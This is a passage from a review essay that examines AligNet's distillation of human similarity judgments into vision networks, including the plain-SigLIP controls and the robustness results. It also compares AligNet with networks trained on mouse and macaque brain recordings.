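The control meets the main requirement of a teacher swap, because the two teachers share the same design and earlier training and differ only in the map fitted to human answers. Plain SigLIP produced about 45% of the students' total gain on the part of Levels that compares broadly different things, about two-thirds on the other two parts, and about a third on THINGS. The rest of the gain depended on the human answers, which is good evidence that students can inherit human similarity judgments through a surrogate.

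The effect of plain SigLIP varied by student. It raised one ImageNet-trained transformer from 36% to 56% on broadly different things, but lowered DINOv2, which had learned without labels, from 57% to 49%. Plain SigLIP itself scored 50%, so, as with the robot policies, matching a worse teacher made a good student worse. The human-fitted version of SigLIP scored 68%, and its DINOv2 student scored 69%.

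Another comparison shows how much human answers help just by reweighting a network's existing features. When Muttenthaler and colleagues froze the smaller SigLIP and fitted only a linear map to human answers, it scored 68.2% on broadly different things, nearly the 68.5% it reached with AligNet. The captioning network did slightly better with the map alone than with AligNet. But an ImageNet-trained transformer scored only 41.0% with a map, compared with 67.7% with AligNet. Networks with broader training seem to have had the necessary distinctions already, while the ImageNet networks had to learn many of them from SigLIP.

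Training with the human-fitted teacher also moved photographs from the same category closer together in the student's representation, while training with plain SigLIP moved them apart, perhaps because the representation came to depend more on features such as colour and style. To check this, the researchers took one student from each teacher, chose the 200 same-category pairs of photographs whose similarity differed most between the two students, and asked 49 people to rate how similar each pair was in meaning. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with the similarities in the human-fitted teacher's student and at −0.12 with those in the plain SigLIP student.

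That difference is larger than it would be for typical photographs. The selection contained only cases of extreme disagreement between the students, so if one matched people well, the other was almost bound to match them badly. Participants also had instructions to ignore superficial visual features. The experiment shows that the human-fitted student was better at grouping photographs by meaning, but it doesn't establish that the student sees them as people do.

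### Where the classification gains come from

AligNet improved accuracy in 32 of 40 tests in which a readout learned from one labelled example per class. For DINOv2, accuracy at recognising pet breeds rose 2.7-fold. The control students, whose teacher was plain SigLIP, improved nearly as much, which suggests that most of the gain came from something other than human-like similarity. Muttenthaler and colleagues attribute the gains "in large part" to the teacher network and the distillation method.

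The human answers still improved classification by a small but statistically significant amount. AligNet apparently did better than the control in 80 of 110 combinations of student and dataset. Anyone who saw only the before-and-after results would greatly overestimate how much the human answers helped.

The students also did better on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that networks tend to misclassify and people usually recognise. Their accuracy rose by 5.6 points on average and by up to 9.5. It rose by an average of only 1.8 points on corrupted photographs and 1.4 on sketches, sculptures and other depictions, and the SigLIP students got slightly worse on both. This pattern makes sense if AligNet mainly gives students clearer categories, because clearer categories help less when blur and noise damage the evidence a student needs to find the category.

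Muttenthaler and colleagues describe the gains in robustness as comparable to those of dedicated methods, but their comparison is hard to interpret. It takes the other methods' results from a survey, in which an ordinary vision transformer scores 34.3 on corrupted photographs, while the AligNet version scores 72.3. AligNet can't account for that 38-point difference if its average gain in their own tests was 1.8 points. The two sets of figures probably differ in how the researchers trained the networks or calculated the scores.

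AligNet also improved every student on BREEDS, which tests whether a classifier that learned about dogs from some breeds can recognise others. BREEDS consists of ImageNet photographs, and AligNet's triplets came from the whole ImageNet training set, so the students had probably already been trained on the test breeds, with a teacher that grouped them with other dogs. A randomly initialised transformer trained only on AligNet did about as well as the pretrained students on two of the four BREEDS tests, but it reached only about 27% on one-shot ImageNet classification, compared with 56% for a SigLIP of the same size.

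The best sign that human judgments helped on BREEDS is that the large SigLIP network itself improved after AligNet training. Copying its own earlier knowledge could not have caused the improvement, but further training on triplets of ImageNet photographs could have contributed. Distilling SigLIP into itself without the human alignment would measure that contribution.

### How far does the human likeness reach?

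Google DeepMind (2025), where several of the researchers worked, presented AligNet as a step towards "more intuitive and trustworthy AI systems". That claim depends partly on students becoming more human-like in ways other than judging similarity, but most of the evidence comes from similarity tests. In some of these tests, people rated pairs on a scale or arranged images on a screen instead of choosing the odd one out. AligNet also improved the students' match with people on these tests, so the students learned more than the format of one task.

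The gains depended on the type of object. AligNet students matched people's similarity ratings within a category better for animals and cars, but there was no clear difference for fruit, furniture or vegetables. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest the reason is that THINGS contains more concepts related to animals and cars. If so, the surrogate is a less reliable stand-in for people on objects that the original questions covered poorly, even though it produces an output for every photograph.

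A test of low-level perception found even less change. The networks had to predict which distorted version of a small photograph patch, such as a blurred one, people find more similar to the original. None of the five networks changed by more than two points on any type of distortion, and one became slightly worse on one group of distortions. A large change was unlikely because the researchers tested the networks' early layers, while AligNet trains on the last layer. Even so, "human similarity" covers several kinds of judgment, and a network can improve on one while hardly changing on another.

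Classification accuracy also can't show whether a student recognizes things the way people do, because a student can become more accurate without making human mistakes. A more direct test would give the same difficult photographs to people and to students of both SigLIP versions, then compare their wrong answers. If learning from human similarity judgments also makes recognition more human, the human-fitted teacher's students should make more of the mistakes that people make than the other teacher's students do.

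Muttenthaler and colleagues also trained two of the students directly on the original human answers in THINGS, without a surrogate. Almost every setting lowered one-shot ImageNet accuracy below its starting value. These students also predicted new THINGS answers less well than AligNet students did, apparently because they had overfitted to only 1,854 images. The amount of data doesn't fully explain AligNet's advantage, since it kept most of its benefit for classification with a hundredth of its ImageNet photographs or triplets. Its probabilities and its choice of triplets may also have mattered.

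### Human alignment and monkey neurons

If AligNet made networks generally more like people, those networks might also predict brain activity better. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine AligNet models and recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex (IT), an area late in the visual system that is important for recognising objects.

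They mainly asked which features different networks share. For each of 162 vision networks, they built a table of similarities among 22,248 THINGS images. They then found a matrix W, with 50 columns and no negative entries, that makes WWᵀ as close as possible to the table. Each column of W is a dimension, such as one with high values for animals or for red things. A dimension's universality score measures how consistently it reappears in the other networks.

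Networks with more universal dimensions better predicted both monkey IT activity (correlation of 0.74) and human odd-one-out choices (0.76). AligNet training raised universality in eight of the nine models and improved their predictions of IT activity and human choices.

The human choices were from THINGS, like the answers used to fit AligNet's surrogate, so improvement there was unsurprising. The improvement for IT is more interesting, because AligNet uses no brain recordings. But it could still come from SigLIP. All the students learned from the same teacher, which would tend to give them some of the same dimensions even without the human answers. Repeating the analysis with students of plain SigLIP would show whether the human answers made AligNet's students better models of monkey neurons.

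### Training on brain recordings

Researchers have also used brain recordings as the teacher. For *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) recorded thousands of neurons in the visual cortex of mice looking at natural images. They trained a network to classify images, with a relational loss that penalised differences between how similar two images were in the network's representations and how similar they were in the neurons' responses. Neurons respond differently each time an animal sees the same image, so the researchers reduced this noise by fitting a predictive model to the responses and calculating the similarities from its predictions. The immediate teacher was therefore a surrogate network here too.

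The student was more accurate on noisy images than ordinary and control networks were, and more resistant to adversarial attacks, so the recordings were useful. But these results don't establish that the student inherited a mouse's behaviour, because nobody had measured how the mice would classify those images.

In *Towards Robust Vision by Multi-Task Learning on Monkey Visual Cortex*, Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021) replaced the similarity loss with a second task. Their network classified images and also predicted the responses of neurons in monkey V1, the first cortical area to process visual input. It became more robust to distortions absent from its training images. A second task can regularise a network whatever the task is, so they also used shuffled neural data as a control. Shuffling keeps the range of responses but breaks the link between each response and its image.

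*Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations...* (Dapello, Kar and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct evidence about behaviour. It used recordings from the IT cortex of six macaques and a CKA-based loss to adjust a late layer of image classifiers. Networks whose layer more closely resembled IT in animals left out of the training better matched the pattern of human successes and errors on individual images, and they also tended to be more robust to adversarial attacks.

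This is a stronger test than most of AligNet's, because the student was trained to match monkey brain activity and tested on human object recognition. It also shows that the effect can be narrow, since the improvements carried over to images with a different visual style but not to object categories missing from the recordings. A student that had acquired a general primate way of recognising objects should have improved on those categories too.

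*Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs Using a Deep CCA Neural Data Regularizer* (Pirlot, Gerum and colleagues, 2022) made the comparison more flexible by using deep canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA looks for directions in two sets of data that vary together, and the deep version first passes each set through its own learned nonlinear network. With monkey recordings as the teacher, this method raised classification accuracy more than earlier brain-based losses did and improved robustness to attacks. But as with a powerful projection in a hint loss, the learned networks can do some of the matching, so a rise in accuracy doesn't show how much of the brain's representation the student acquired.

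Training a network to be robust doesn't necessarily make it resemble the brain more closely, though several of these studies treat robustness as a sign that a student has become more brain-like. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared networks with neurons in macaque V4 and IT by how strongly each favoured one class over another on individual images. Adversarial training made nine networks less like ordinary networks but no more like the neurons. A network can evidently become robust in more than one way, so researchers need a control before attributing a brain-trained student's robustness to the brain.

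Such a control is easier when the teacher is a network, as in Pogoncheff and Beyeler's experiments with corrupted photographs, which drew on these brain studies.

### What a surrogate can't fix

A surrogate can label as many triplets as training needs, but its labels for new triplets are only predictions of what people would choose. On Levels, AligNet's surrogate matched the majority human choice for 68% of triplets of broadly different things, but for only 59% of triplets from a single category, where the human ceiling was 66%. THINGS has one image per object, so the surrogate's training data included no human judgments about which of three similar dogs was the odd one out, and on such triplets a student learns mostly from SigLIP.

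The surrogate also has no human readout. It can reproduce the judgment that a wolf is more like a dog than a car, but not the point at which a person would stop calling a blurred photograph a dog and start calling it a wolf. AligNet's students learn that boundary from the labels used to train their readouts. Brain recordings from IT have the same limitation, because they don't include the later processing that turns IT activity into a decision.

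Noise limits how precisely anyone can know the teacher. With five answers per triplet, a 3–2 majority could easily go the other way with five different people. Averaging more answers would reduce the noise, but the average isn't any one person's function. In the average, two groups with consistent but opposite views would look the same as one group that couldn't decide. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that judgments may vary between individuals and cultures and that their models ignore context. They add that a perfect match might be undesirable, since human judgments contain errors and contradictions.

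Researchers could still do a form of teacher swap with people by collecting answers from two groups that already differ, such as bird experts and beginners. They could fit one surrogate to each group, starting from the same network and using the same number of answers, then distil each surrogate into a separate copy of the same student network. If each student then sorted new birds more like the people behind its own surrogate, and confused the same species as those people, the experiment would show that human similarity judgments can pass on human recognition.
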